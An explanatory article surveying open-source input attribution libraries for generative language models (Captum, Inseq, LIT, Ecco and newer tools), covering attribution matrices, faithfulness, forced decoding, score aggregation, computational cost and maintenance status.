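# Open-source toolkits for input attribution in generative language models

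## What it means to attribute generated text to its input

Input attribution methods estimate how much each part of a language model's input contributed to the text it generated. If a user asks a model "Does 3 + 3 equal 6?" and it answers "yes", an attribution method gives each piece of the question a number. A large number means that the answer depended heavily on that piece. Researchers use these scores to trace errors, look for social bias and, in machine translation, detect output that has no basis in the source text. Input attribution covers only the text the model reads as it generates, whereas *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) defines data attribution as estimating the effect of the examples the model was trained on.

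Most users compute the scores with an open-source library, and four matter most here. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) presents a general attribution library for PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) introduces LIT, a browser interface for exploring how a model behaves on a dataset. *Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) describes a library that draws interactive pictures of a model's inner workings in a programming notebook. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) presents a library that specialises in generated text and takes many of its methods from Captum.

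### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text and often only pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. When Alammar asked GPT2-XL, an early model from OpenAI, for the year of Shakespeare's birth, it correctly produced 1564, but as two tokens, "15" and "64", because its vocabulary had no single token for that number. Ordinary words can also be split. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "spending", which a tokenizer may split into "_sp" and "ending". Attribution scores initially apply to individual tokens, so Ecco shows one set of scores for "15" and another for "64".

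The model next looks up each token in a table that has one row for every entry in the vocabulary. The row is the token's embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token in all later calculations. Attribution methods that use derivatives measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. A word such as "teacher" can't vary by a tiny amount, so these methods work on the numbers in its embedding instead. They produce a score for every number in the vector, and the software must then combine those scores into one per token.

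The layers of the network transform these vectors and mix information between positions, chiefly through a mechanism called attention. At the end the model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a raw score for that token as the next one. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{\ell_w}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{\ell_v}}$$

Here $\ell_w$ is the logit of token $w$ and $V$ is the vocabulary. If there are only three candidates, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the second candidate's logit to 2 lowers the first candidate's probability to 0.47, even though the first candidate's logit stays the same. Adding the same amount to all three logits does not change the probabilities, which is why *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that logits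 have no absolute scale.

The generation software then picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the input and runs the calculation again for the next position. An attribution method can explain the probability that the model gave to the chosen token, but not why a random draw picked that token over another.

Generative language models use two designs, which differ in where the input sits. A decoder-only model, such as those in the GPT and Llama series, keeps the prompt and the growing answer in one sequence, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In an encoder-decoder model, as *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, an encoder processes the source text in both directions, and a decoder writes the output from left to right using the encoder's result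 and its own earlier tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that developers originally designed encoder-decoder models such as T5 for translation and summarisation, where source and output are distinct texts, and that decoder-only models have since largely replaced them for general use. But when Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds at sizes from about 150 million to about 8 billion parameters for *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, the encoder-decoder models did as well or better on various tasks after instruction tuning (further training on examples of instructions and answers) and ran considerably more efficiently, though the decoder-only models made better use of computing power during initial training.

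### From a list of scores to a matrix

Attribution is easiest to follow in a classifier, a model that sorts a text into one of a few categories. The classifier makes one prediction, so the method returns one score per input token. In a typical case from Tenney and colleagues, a film-review classifier labelled the sentence "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as negative, and "not" and "ultimate" had high scores. They checked this by editing the sentence. Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive.

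Generated text consists of many predictions. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each step as a classification in its own right, with the vocabulary as the list of categories and an input that is one token longer than at the step before. Each step yields its own list of scores. Side by side, the lists form an attribution matrix, in which the entry $A_{ij}$ is the score of input token $i$ for the prediction of output token $j$. The opening illustration in the Inseq paper shows a model that receives "To innovate one should" and continues with "think outside the box". Sarti and colleagues give these values:

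| Input token | think | outside | the | box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| innovate | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |
| should | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| think | | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| outside | | | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| the | | | | 0.35 |
| *Probability of the output token* | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Each column explains one output token, and its scores add up to 1 (the last column, as printed, adds up to 1.04). The caption doesn't name a model or method, so the table is best read as an illustration of the format of such results. The words "think", "outside" and "the" appear first as outputs along the top and then as inputs down the side. The corner is blank because a token cannot contribute to a prediction the model made before that token existed.

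The table has 22 scores. In general, a prompt of $P$ tokens and an output of $Y$ tokens give $PY + Y(Y-1)/2$ scores, so a 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer produces 624,750. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) instead adds up the log probabilities of all the output tokens and explains that total, which leaves one score per prompt token, as with a classifier. These scores no longer show which part of the answer a given prompt token affected.

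In the illustration, the share of the total attribution that falls on the generated prefix (the output tokens already written) rises quickly, from zero for "think" to 0.47 for "outside", 0.80 for "the" and a little over 0.80 for "box". This is reasonable, since almost anyone who reads "think outside the" can supply the last word without seeing the prompt. But a user who wants to know why the prompt led to this phrase learns very little from the last column. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in a French sentence, where most of the score for "noir" falls on the words just before it, "Le chien est". The paper uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such scores as an answer to a question about the prompt.

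A low score for a prompt token in a late column does not show that the token had little influence on the word, because the matrix records only direct contributions at each step. "Should" scores only 0.02 for "box", but it scores 0.25 for "think", which in turn scores 0.15 for "box". *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which deals with models that take images as well as text, also traces indirect contributions, because in those models evidence from the input often reaches the final answer through written intermediate reasoning.

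With an encoder-decoder model, the matrix has two blocks, one for the source text and one for the generated prefix. Sarti and colleagues show this with M2M-100, a translation model that rendered "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", where "zijn" means "his". They point out that the source word "teacher" scored only 0.03 for the prediction of "zijn", while the already generated words "leraar" (a male teacher) and "verliest" (loses) scored 0.13 and 0.18. However, the largest score in the column, 0.21, belongs to "her", the word that the model mistranslated. This score indicates that "her" mattered for the choice of "zijn", but not that it favoured a masculine pronoun over a feminine one, because an English possessive would raise the chance of any Dutch possessive, right or wrong.

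Attribution scores come mostly from two families of methods. A gradient-based method calculates the derivative of the model's output score with respect to the input embeddings. In the simplest version, the highest scores go to the tokens for which a slight change in embedding would change the output most. A perturbation-based method removes or replaces part of the input, runs the model again and records how far the output score changes. It doesn't need access to the model's weights, only the ability to run the model repeatedly and read its output probabilities. The two families are closely related. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) notes that a gradient is the limiting case of a perturbation as the change to the input shrinks towards zero.

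### Faithfulness and plausibility

The scores for "innovate" in the table above look wrong, though they may not be. It is the only word in the prompt with much meaning, and it fits the advice to think outside the box, yet it scores almost nothing, while "To" scores 0.70 for the first generated word.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) supplies the usual terms for the difference. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. Attribution scores are faithful to the extent that they reflect what the model used. The row for "innovate" is implausible but could still be faithful, because a model may complete a stock phrase from cues that no human reader would name. Conversely, scores that fall on exactly the words a person would have underlined may reflect little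 of what the model used.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the second danger with an invented system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings of an explanation nor the performance of its users can measure faithfulness. It is therefore a mistake, though an easy one, to run three methods from an attribution library and keep the result that makes the most sense.

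Jacovi and Goldberg also identify an assumption that researchers make when they treat a coloured sentence as an explanation, which is that the parts of the input contribute independently. Language often violates this assumption. In a review that calls a film "not bad", the praise comes from the two words together, but one score per token has to divide it between them. Any summary of a large calculation loses some information in this way, so they ask for faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree, which may vary with the task or the kind of input. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure that degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They rely instead on indirect tests, and the conclusions can change with the task and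 the model.

### Why tools for generated text came later

Captum offered its general methods in 2020, but functions for applying them conveniently to large generative models came only with version 0.7, which Miglani and colleagues described in December 2023. LIT could display generated text from the beginning, but in their example of a faulty summary, Tenney and colleagues searched the training data for similar passages rather than scoring the input. Ecco scored the input for each generated token in 2021, at first only for models based on GPT-2, and Alammar remarked that the literature mostly concerned classification. In 2023, Sarti and colleagues listed four other popular tools (ERASER, Thermostat, transformers-interpret and ferret) that still did not support generation.

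Part of the reason is that attribution methods were developed around models that do not write text. Ferrando and colleagues observe that earlier surveys of interpretability in language processing concentrated on models like BERT, which has an encoder but no decoder. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik and Bastian (2026) argue that most attribution techniques still suit encoders better than decoder-only generation, though they are proposing their own replacement.

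Generation is also harder to attribute than classification. Sarti and colleagues note that attribution must be repeated at every step, which takes more computation, and that each new token must be added to the input before the next step. Poché and colleagues estimate that a typical attribution takes 10 to 100 runs of the model, or 5 to 20 gradient calculations. A classifier needs this once per text, while a 200-token answer can need it up to 200 times if the method treats every token as a separate prediction. The size of the vocabulary also makes the scores harder to interpret. Explaining why a classifier chose "positive" means explaining why it did not choose "negative", but a generated word has tens of thousands of alternatives, many of them near-synonyms that would have worked just as well. A score for the chosen word does not show which of these it was chosen over.

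## Choosing a library

The four libraries differ mainly in how much of the work they do for the user. Captum's general methods work with almost any neural network, but the user has to repeat the calculation for each output token. Captum now also has separate classes that automate this for language models. Inseq processes whole datasets of generated text and saves the results. LIT and Ecco focus on displaying results.

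### Captum

Captum's general methods treat a language model like any other PyTorch network. The user supplies the network, an input array of numbers, the position of the output to explain and, for many methods, a baseline (the neutral input against which the method measures each contribution). The method returns a score for each number in the input, in an array of the same shape.

Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the library's page on the Python package repository PyPI, demonstrates this on a network small enough to check by hand, with three inputs, three hidden units and two outputs. The baseline sets every input to zero. The page applies integrated gradients, which moves from the baseline to the actual input in small steps and adds up each number's effect along the way. For the first of two test inputs, the scores are −0.59, −1.55 and −1.01. Their sum, −3.15, equals the change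 in the explained output from 1.00 at the baseline to −2.15 at the input.

The first number in the second test input scores exactly zero, although it feeds two active hidden units. The weights in the example show that it raises the output by twice its value through one unit and lowers it by the same amount through the other. Captum's guidance is to read a zero as no contribution, but a zero score for a word in a prompt can result from the same kind of cancellation.

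Since version 0.7.0, Captum has included two classes that supply the extra code needed to apply these methods to generated text. LLMAttribution wraps a perturbation-based method, and LLMGradientAttribution wraps a gradient-based one. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, the user supplies a method already attached to a model, the model's tokenizer and a prompt. The model must follow the programming conventions of Hugging Face, which makes Transformers, a widely used library for loading and running open language models. The user may also supply the answer to explain. Otherwise the model generates one, with a default limit of 25 tokens.

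Captum's most useful feature for generated text is that it lets the user decide what counts as one part of the prompt. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, a collection of the project's release notes, includes an example whose prompt is a template with five blanks. The template describes where a person lives and what they do for a living, and the model continues with the person's interests. The user fills the blanks with "Dave", "Palm Coast", "FL", "lawyer" and "His", and gives "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her" as replacements. Captum then scores five features instead of every token, and the template's fixed words get no score.

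Each score now measures something someone might want to know, such as how much it mattered that the person was a lawyer and not a doctor. But if the software replaces one blank at a time, it produces prompts in which Sarah has "his" interests or Palm Coast is in Washington State, and the score then includes the effect of the mismatch. A user can avoid this by treating the name and pronoun as one feature, and the city and state as another.

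Captum's LLMAttribution gives each feature a score for the whole answer and, with most methods, a score for each output token. It supports five methods. Feature ablation removes or replaces one feature at a time. Two Shapley value methods, one exact and one based on sampling, average a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features. LIME and KernelSHAP fit a simple model to the results of many perturbations, and in Captum they return scores only for the whole answer. LLMAttribution scores only the prompt, so measuring the effect of earlier output tokens requires another tool.

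Captum also lists methods for scoring layers and individual neurons, testing whether a model relies on a human-defined concept, and tracing predictions back to training examples. For models that accept images in the prompt, LLMAttribution's results can include a heat map over the image. Captum 0.8.0 added two more gradient-based methods for language models and, according to Ecosyste.ms, let perturbation-based methods reuse some of the model's intermediate results.

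### Inseq

Inseq requires less preparation. The user names a model and an attribution method, then passes in a text. The main example on its PyPI page uses three commands to load an English-to-French translation model, attribute its translation of a sentence, and display the result. Inseq generates the translation, computes the scores at each step, and reduces them to one per token.

Inseq outputs an attribution matrix for each text. With an encoder-decoder model, users can choose whether the matrix includes the generated prefix as well as the source. Inseq can also return the values of step functions, which compute numbers such as the probability of the chosen token or the entropy of the model's prediction (a measure of uncertainty). It lists 14 step functions, and users can add their own. These functions can also serve as the attribution target.

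Inseq lists twelve attribution methods: seven based on gradients, four on perturbation and one on attention weights. Several have no counterpart in Captum, including two variants of integrated gradients designed for text and two methods added in version 0.6.0, value zeroing and ReAGent. Inseq's *v0.6.0* explains the latter two. Value zeroing blocks the information that one position passes to the others inside the network and measures how much their internal representations change. ReAGent replaces input tokens with plausible alternatives from a language model, which avoids the unnatural inputs produced by replacing tokens with zeros. The 2023 paper describes version 0.4.0, so it omits three of the twelve methods.

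Inseq's main advantage over the other three libraries is its support for working with many texts. One command attributes an entire dataset, and the example on PyPI translates 20 English sentences into Italian in batches of eight and writes the results to a web page. Users can restrict the calculation to a span of the output, which Sarti and colleagues recommend for studies of a single phenomenon, such as how a translation model chooses a pronoun. Inseq saves results as JSON, a common text format for data, with a record of how it produced them. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, users can also save one compressed file per text and export the scores to pandas, the standard Python library for working with tables. Another command, attribute-context, finds the parts of an output that depend on earlier context.

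Gradient-based methods need more memory than generation alone, which is a problem with large models. Inseq has supported these methods on models with 8-bit weights since version 0.4.0. In an example on Ecosyste.ms, attributing 20 tokens from GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, took less than 6 gigabytes of graphics memory. Version 0.5.0 extended support to 4-bit models and to Petals, a system for running one model across several computers, with a 65-billion-parameter Llama model as the example. Version 0.6.0 added support for spreading the calculation over several graphics processors.

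There is little evidence that attribution scores stay the same when a model's weights are stored at lower precision. Sarti and colleagues found very small differences between 8-bit and full-precision results, but they describe their check as minimal, and it covered a single case study with GPT-2. Before attributing a dataset with a 4-bit model, it makes sense to compare its scores on a small sample with those from the same model at higher precision.

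Inseq works only with models that Transformers can load, and its developers promise support for most of those, not all. They also chose not to include measures of how good an explanation is. According to Inseq's documentation in 2024, they wanted to keep the library focused and planned instead to work on evaluation with the developers of ferret, another interpretability library. Captum includes two such measures, infidelity and sensitivity.

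Many of Inseq's methods run on Captum's code, so installing Inseq also installs Captum. If a researcher computes integrated gradients in both libraries and gets the same answer, the second result doesn't independently confirm the first, because an error in Captum's implementation would appear in both.

### LIT and Ecco

LIT takes more setup than Inseq but less programming afterwards. The user wraps a model and a dataset in short Python code that declares the inputs and outputs. LIT then opens a browser page with linked panels, so that selecting an example in one panel updates the others. The most important module for generated text is Sequence Salience. The user selects a passage of the output, and the module colours the prompt by how much each part contributed. It can show the scores by token, word, sentence or paragraph, which suits long prompts.

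Ecco takes the name of a Transformers model and a prompt, then generates text in a notebook. Pointing at an output token shows the attribution scores of the tokens before it. Ecco also displays hidden states, the vectors passed from one layer to the next, by showing which tokens the model would rank highest if it had to predict from an intermediate layer. Another view groups neurons that become active together. These views can help users look for the origin of a surprising attribution score inside the network, but they don't prove it on their own.

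Sarti and colleagues, who developed Inseq, compared it with both libraries in 2023. They complained that LIT had no built-in support for Transformers models, that its elaborate interface took a long time to learn, and that it did not allow interactive evaluation of individual examples. LIT's developers have since added ready-made wrappers for generative models from Hugging Face, so the first complaint is out of date. The complaint about individual examples is hard to reconcile with the original LIT paper, in which Tenney and colleagues edited a film review. How hard LIT is to learn is a matter of opinion, but a page full of linked panels is certainly more to take in than a single coloured matrix.

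The Inseq paper describes Ecco as closer to Inseq than the other libraries are, though with only slight overlap. It considers Inseq better for systematic measurement over many examples and Ecco better for visualising a model's internals, which still seems a fair division. Ecco's first version was restricted to models based on GPT-2, but the paper notes that Ecco began to support encoder-decoder models while Inseq was being developed, so that restriction no longer applies.

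### Newer libraries

Several newer projects offer features that are limited in the four older libraries. Interpreto, from Poché and colleagues, supports both classifiers and generative models from Hugging Face, and combines attribution with methods that explain a model through human-readable concepts. LXT implements layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. This method passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs according to fixed rules. The rules depend on the type of layer, so a new model design may need new code.

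ContextCite is a narrower tool that identifies which sentences of a supplied document led to a given statement in the answer. It removes random sets of sentences, measures how the probability of the original answer changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. IBM's ICX360 also focuses on the prompt and the context within it, and includes perturbation-based and gradient-based methods. SHAP is an older general library for Shapley values that can also explain generated text.

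### Releases and maintenance

A library that depends on Transformers can stop working when Transformers changes, so a user needs to know whether anyone still maintains it. Captum and Inseq both had new releases in 2026. Captum, by Kokhlikyan and colleagues, reached version 0.9.0 on 17 April 2026, about thirteen months after 0.8.0 and twenty-eight months after 0.7.0. It needs Python 3.10 or later and PyTorch 2.3 or later. The developers retired Captum Insights, a visual interface, after version 0.8.0, so tutorials that use it need that version or earlier.

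Inseq has been released less regularly. Sarti and colleagues published five versions between December 2022 and December 2023, and version 0.6.0 followed in April 2024. Version 0.7.0 came out almost 22 months later, on 2 February 2026, with interactive visualisations and new ways of combining scores. Version 0.7.1 came out on 6 March. The current version runs on Python 3.10 to 3.13, so a project that has moved to Python 3.14 needs a separate Python installation to use Inseq.

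Since the long gap between releases, some sites have listed outdated versions of Inseq. The list on Ecosyste.ms stops at 0.6.0, which makes the project look abandoned. In June 2026, a page generated from Sarti and colleagues' GitHub repository still gave 0.7.0 as the latest release, although 0.7.1 had been available for almost three months. PyPI is the safer place to check because it distributes the files that users install.

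Recent activity is a better sign of a library's health than popularity, and Inseq appears active, though small. beam's *inseq-team/inseq*, a page on a site that tracks AI software, listed 13 contributors and a last code change in late April 2026. The release notes credit Gabriele Sarti with most of the merged changes, so the project depends heavily on one person. Captum belongs to the PyTorch project on GitHub, and different people have published its recent releases. Before starting a long study with LIT, Ecco or one of the newer libraries, a user should check the latest release date on PyPI and run a short example with the intended model.

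### The libraries compared

| Library | What the user supplies | What comes back | Built on | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, general methods | A PyTorch network, an input array and usually a baseline | One score for each number in the input | PyTorch | The user writes the loop over output tokens |
| Captum, language model classes | A method attached to a model, a tokenizer and a prompt divided into features | Scores per prompt feature for the whole answer and usually for each output token | PyTorch, with Hugging Face conventions | No scores for the generated prefix |
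| Inseq | The names of a model and a method, and a text or dataset | An attribution matrix per text and optional step scores, which the user can save | Transformers and Captum | Only Transformers models, and no built-in measures of explanation quality |
| LIT | Python wrappers for a model and a dataset | Linked panels in a browser | Its own server, which accepts models from different frameworks | Less convenient for extracting scores for later analysis |
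| Ecco | The name of a Transformers model and a prompt | Interactive pictures in a notebook | Transformers | Better for single examples than for datasets |

### Which library suits which user

LIT is a good starting point for someone who writes prompts and can run the model on their own hardware. Prompt writers often want to know why the model ignored one instruction in a long prompt, and LIT's Sequence Salience can show a score for each sentence without any code beyond the setup. Captum is the better choice if a program fills in the same prompt template thousands of times. It can treat each blank in the template as a feature and show which one affects the answer most.

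For a researcher who has to score a dataset, Inseq is the obvious choice, since it already handles batches, saved results and exports. However, the amount of computation needs planning. One example on Inseq's PyPI page uses integrated gradients with 500 steps to explain nine generated tokens, which takes 4,500 gradient calculations for a three-word prompt. A thousand such texts would need 4.5 million. It makes sense to try the analysis on a few texts, restrict it to the relevant span of the output and check whether fewer steps give almost the same scores.

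A user with only API access is limited to perturbation-based methods, and none of the four libraries offers a simple way to run them. Inseq has to load the model, and Captum's LLMAttribution needs one that behaves like a Hugging Face model. But Captum's general feature ablation lets the user replace the network with any function that returns a number. That function could send an altered prompt to the service and return the log probability of the original answer. For a prompt with ten features, this takes eleven requests, one for the full prompt and one for each feature removed. Exact Shapley values would take 1,024 requests.

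Many services don't return the probability of a text that the user supplies, and some return no probabilities at all. The function must then compare answers, for example by sending each altered prompt twenty times and counting how often the model reaches the same conclusion. The ten-feature example now needs 220 requests, and random variation between answers can hide small effects. ICX360's perturbation-based methods are worth trying before writing such code. Running Inseq on a similar open model costs less, but the scores would describe that model, not the one behind the API.

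A researcher who is testing a new attribution method will probably want both Captum and Inseq. The researcher can start with Captum's toy network, work out the correct scores from its weights, and check whether the new method reproduces them. The method can then be added to Inseq and run on the same generated texts as the twelve existing methods. Sarti and two other contributors are credited with adding ReAGent to the library in this way. Inseq has no measures of explanation quality, so the researcher will have to use Captum's or write new ones to compare the methods' faithfulness.

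## Attributing a generated text one token at a time

Whichever library does the work, attributing a generated text means repeating one calculation for every output token:

1. Fix the output text. Either the model generates it from the prompt or the user supplies it.
2. Give the model the prompt and the generated prefix, which is empty at the first step.
3. Compute the attribution target, the single number whose dependence on the input the method will score. It is often the log probability of the next output token.
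4. Score every input token against that number.
5. Add the output token to the prefix and go back to step 2.
6. After the last token, assemble the attribution matrix.

Inseq generates the whole text before it attributes anything, according to Sarti and colleagues. The attribution loop therefore works the same way for text the model wrote and text the user typed in. If the software samples tokens at random, it is worth saving the output, because a second run may produce a different text.

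### Supplying the output text

Forced decoding makes the model score a text that the user supplies. Sarti and colleagues call this constrained decoding. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) call it teacher forcing in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, which describes LIT's module for prompts. The method is useful for studying an answer that the model should have given but didn't. Tenney and colleagues point out that the user is then asking what would make the model write something, rather than why it wrote it.

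A Captum tutorial shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Given a prompt about the interests of Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, a Llama 2 model continues with "travel, golf, and hiking". The tutorial then computes attribution scores for "playing guitar, hiking, and spending time with his family", which it describes as the model's earlier output. The model may have generated that text in another run, but it did not in the run shown.

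Sarti and colleagues warn users that it is riskier to force a text the model would hardly ever write. Every forced word becomes part of the prefix for later predictions, so one odd word can leave the model continuing a text unlike anything in its training data. The remaining scores then describe its behaviour in that unusual situation.

Another problem with gradient-based scores is that a single unlikely token can dominate their total over a whole text. The derivative of a token's log probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, which is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01. An unlikely token can therefore produce much larger gradients than the tokens around it.

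Forcing an unlikely word can still be useful. Sarti and colleagues did so in an English-to-Dutch example, where they replaced "leraar" (male teacher) with the gender-neutral "leerkracht". Their figures imply that the model gave "leerkracht" a probability of about 0.05, against 0.28 for "leraar". After the replacement, the correct pronoun "haar" (her) had a probability of about 0.85. The replacement was the purpose of the experiment, and the rest of the sentence was ordinary Dutch. Inseq can return each output token's probability with the scores, so a user can check a forced text for words the model gave very low probabilities.

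The tokenizer also has to split the supplied text into the right tokens. Some tokenizers put a start-of-text marker in front of any string, so the marker ends up between the prompt and the answer. Captum's tutorial removes it with an option for skipping tokens, but Captum's reference page for the language model classes doesn't list that option. Users can check the split in the output tokens returned with the result. Captum also accepts the answer as a list of token IDs, and passing the IDs that the model generated avoids splitting the text a second time.

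### Whether to score the generated prefix

With an encoder-decoder model, Inseq's attribute_target setting controls whether the prefix receives scores. Sarti and colleagues recommend including it in most cases, because recent output affects decisions such as when to stop writing. They suggest leaving it out for tasks that concern only the source, such as matching the words of a translation to source words.

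The model still receives the prefix as input when the software leaves it out of the scoring, but the other scores can change. In the original Dutch translation, the five English words have a combined score of 0.44 for "zijn" (his), including 0.21 for "her". If the software scored only those five words and made their scores total 1, the score for "her" would rise to 0.48 with no change in the model.

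With a decoder-only model, a gradient calculation can score both the prompt and the earlier output tokens. In Captum's published source code, the gradient-based class discards the scores for earlier output tokens before returning the result, so it returns scores only for the prompt, as the perturbation-based class does.

The prefix scores are needed to trace how a prompt token affected a later word through an earlier generated one. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* criticises the common practice of setting these scores to zero and adding up the rest, because this treats all intermediate tokens as equally important. Saving the full matrix is safer, because users can drop the prefix rows later but would have to rerun the attribution to recover them.

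### Adding the steps together

Someone who wants one score per prompt token for the whole answer can often get it by adding across the matrix. This works because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is output token number $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the generated prefix at that step. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so for the embedding $e_i$ of a prompt token:

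$$\frac{\partial \log P(y \mid x)}{\partial e_i} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\partial e_i}$$

If the output text is held fixed, the signed gradient scores for each step add up to the score for the whole text. The same is true of integrated gradients if every step uses the same baseline and the same points between baseline and input. It is also true of feature ablation, where each score is a difference between two log probabilities. The total doesn't show what the model might have written from a different prompt, because the output stays fixed throughout the calculation.

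Adding up an input's scores across the generated text can hide opposing effects. Miglani and colleagues scored the effect of "Palm Coast" on three of Dave's interests and got 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking, which add up to −0.07. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that the city hardly mattered, although it made golfing much more likely and hiking much less likely.

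Adding the scores from each step no longer works once the software has discarded the signs. Suppose a prompt token's embedding has two numbers, and its gradient is (3, 4) at one step and (3, −4) at the next. Each gradient has a length of 5, so adding the lengths gives 10. But the gradient for the two steps together is (6, 0), which has a length of 6.

Since version 0.3.3, Inseq by default takes the length of each token's vector of gradient scores, then rescales the results at each generation step to sum to 1, according to Ecosyste.ms. Adding the scores from 50 steps therefore gives all 50 output tokens the same weight, including any that were almost certain regardless of the prompt. A user who wants a total for the whole text can avoid this by adding the signed scores before either operation.

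Drops in plain probability don't add up across tokens either. If removing a word lowers the probabilities of two output tokens from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.6 and 0.5, the separate drops add up to 0.6, but the probability of the pair falls by only 0.42, from 0.72 to 0.30. Captum lets users explain probabilities instead of log probabilities, but its whole-answer score then generally differs from the sum of the token scores.

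### What the loop costs

The amount of computation depends heavily on the method. A forward pass runs the model once, and a backward pass computes the gradients after such a run. For a prompt of 100 tokens and an output of 50, the main options compare as follows:

| Calculation | Working | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | One for each output token | 50 backward |
| Path method, such as integrated gradients, with 50 points | 50 × 50 | 2,500 backward |
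| Removing every input token afresh at each step | 100 + 101 + … + 149 | 6,225 forward |
| Removing every input token once and scoring all later steps together | 100 + 49 | 149 forward |

The two removal counts exclude the runs on the unaltered text, which add 50 passes to one count and one pass to the other. The last row saves so many passes because a decoder-only model computes a prediction at every position in a single pass. If the output text is fixed, the software can remove one prompt token, run the model over the prompt and the full output, and read off the new probabilities of all 50 output tokens. It also has to do this for the first 49 output tokens, but not for the last, which is never used to predict another token.

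Captum offers this choice through the forward_in_tokens option. The option is on by default, and the software steps through the answer one token at a time, as it would during generation. Scoring 100 prompt tokens by feature ablation then takes 5,050 calls to the model, including those for the unaltered prompt. With the option off, it takes 101 calls. The difference in running time is smaller than the difference in calls, because Captum normally reuses stored results for earlier positions, so most of the 5,050 calls process only one new token.

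According to Captum, the faster setting may produce slightly different logits because of internal mechanisms such as the cache of stored results. The two settings should agree in exact arithmetic for an ordinary decoder-only model, but the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. This is unlikely to matter for a word with a large effect, but it could reorder words whose scores are close to zero. Running a few texts both ways shows how large the difference is for a particular model.

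A user who needs only one score per prompt token can skip the loop for gradients as well. Because the steps' scores add up, one backward pass from the total log probability gives the same signed scores as 50 separate passes, and a path method with 50 points needs 50 passes instead of 2,500. Captum's published code for its gradient-based class instead scores each output token separately and then adds the results. More elaborate methods may save less. Pramanik and Bastian's HETA also uses the total log probability for a longer passage, but they report that its computation grows roughly in line with the number of output tokens.

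Since version 0.6.0, two of Inseq's methods, attention weights and value zeroing, have avoided the loop by taking their scores from the last generation step. According to Ecosyste.ms, this means Inseq can no longer return step functions, such as token probabilities, in the same run as attention weights. The user has to collect them in a separate run with a dummy method that does no attribution.

### Settings that save time or memory

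Attributing fewer output tokens saves the most time. Inseq accepts a start and an end position, so attributing five of the 50 tokens with integrated gradients takes 250 backward passes instead of 2,500. The scores for those five should stay the same, because the model still receives the complete prefix at each step.

LIT returns one list of scores for all the output tokens that the user selects, and computes it with a single call to the model. Tenney and colleagues describe a developer whose model suggested quiche Lorraine to a person who can't eat eggs. When the developer selected the recommendation, LIT highlighted a line in one of the prompt's worked examples. That example noted that onion soup contains onions, which the customer disliked, and then recommended it anyway. The scores led the developer to this mistake, though Tenney and colleagues don't report whether correcting it was enough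 to change the model's advice.

Batching several texts should affect scores only through rounding, if the software handles padding correctly. The release notes for Inseq 0.5.0 list a fix to batching during generation and another to exported scores when attribution starts partway through the output. Results produced with either feature in older versions are worth checking, and an easy way is to attribute the same text alone and in a batch.

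LIT caches the answers to earlier requests. Captum instead caches the model's intermediate results, but only in its perturbation-based class. Its gradient-based class runs the whole sequence again for each output token.

Storing a model's weights at lower precision is more likely to alter the scores, because it changes the model. The small 8-bit check by Sarti and colleagues remains the main evidence that the effect is minor. Captum's tutorial loads a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at 4-bit precision and spreads it over the available graphics processors, but it doesn't compare the scores with those from the original weights. Using several processors doesn't change the weights, so any differences should again come from rounding.

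### Long reasoning outputs

Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that integrated gradients can take over 10 hours to explain one 5,000-token output. With 50 points for each token, the method would need 250,000 backward passes.

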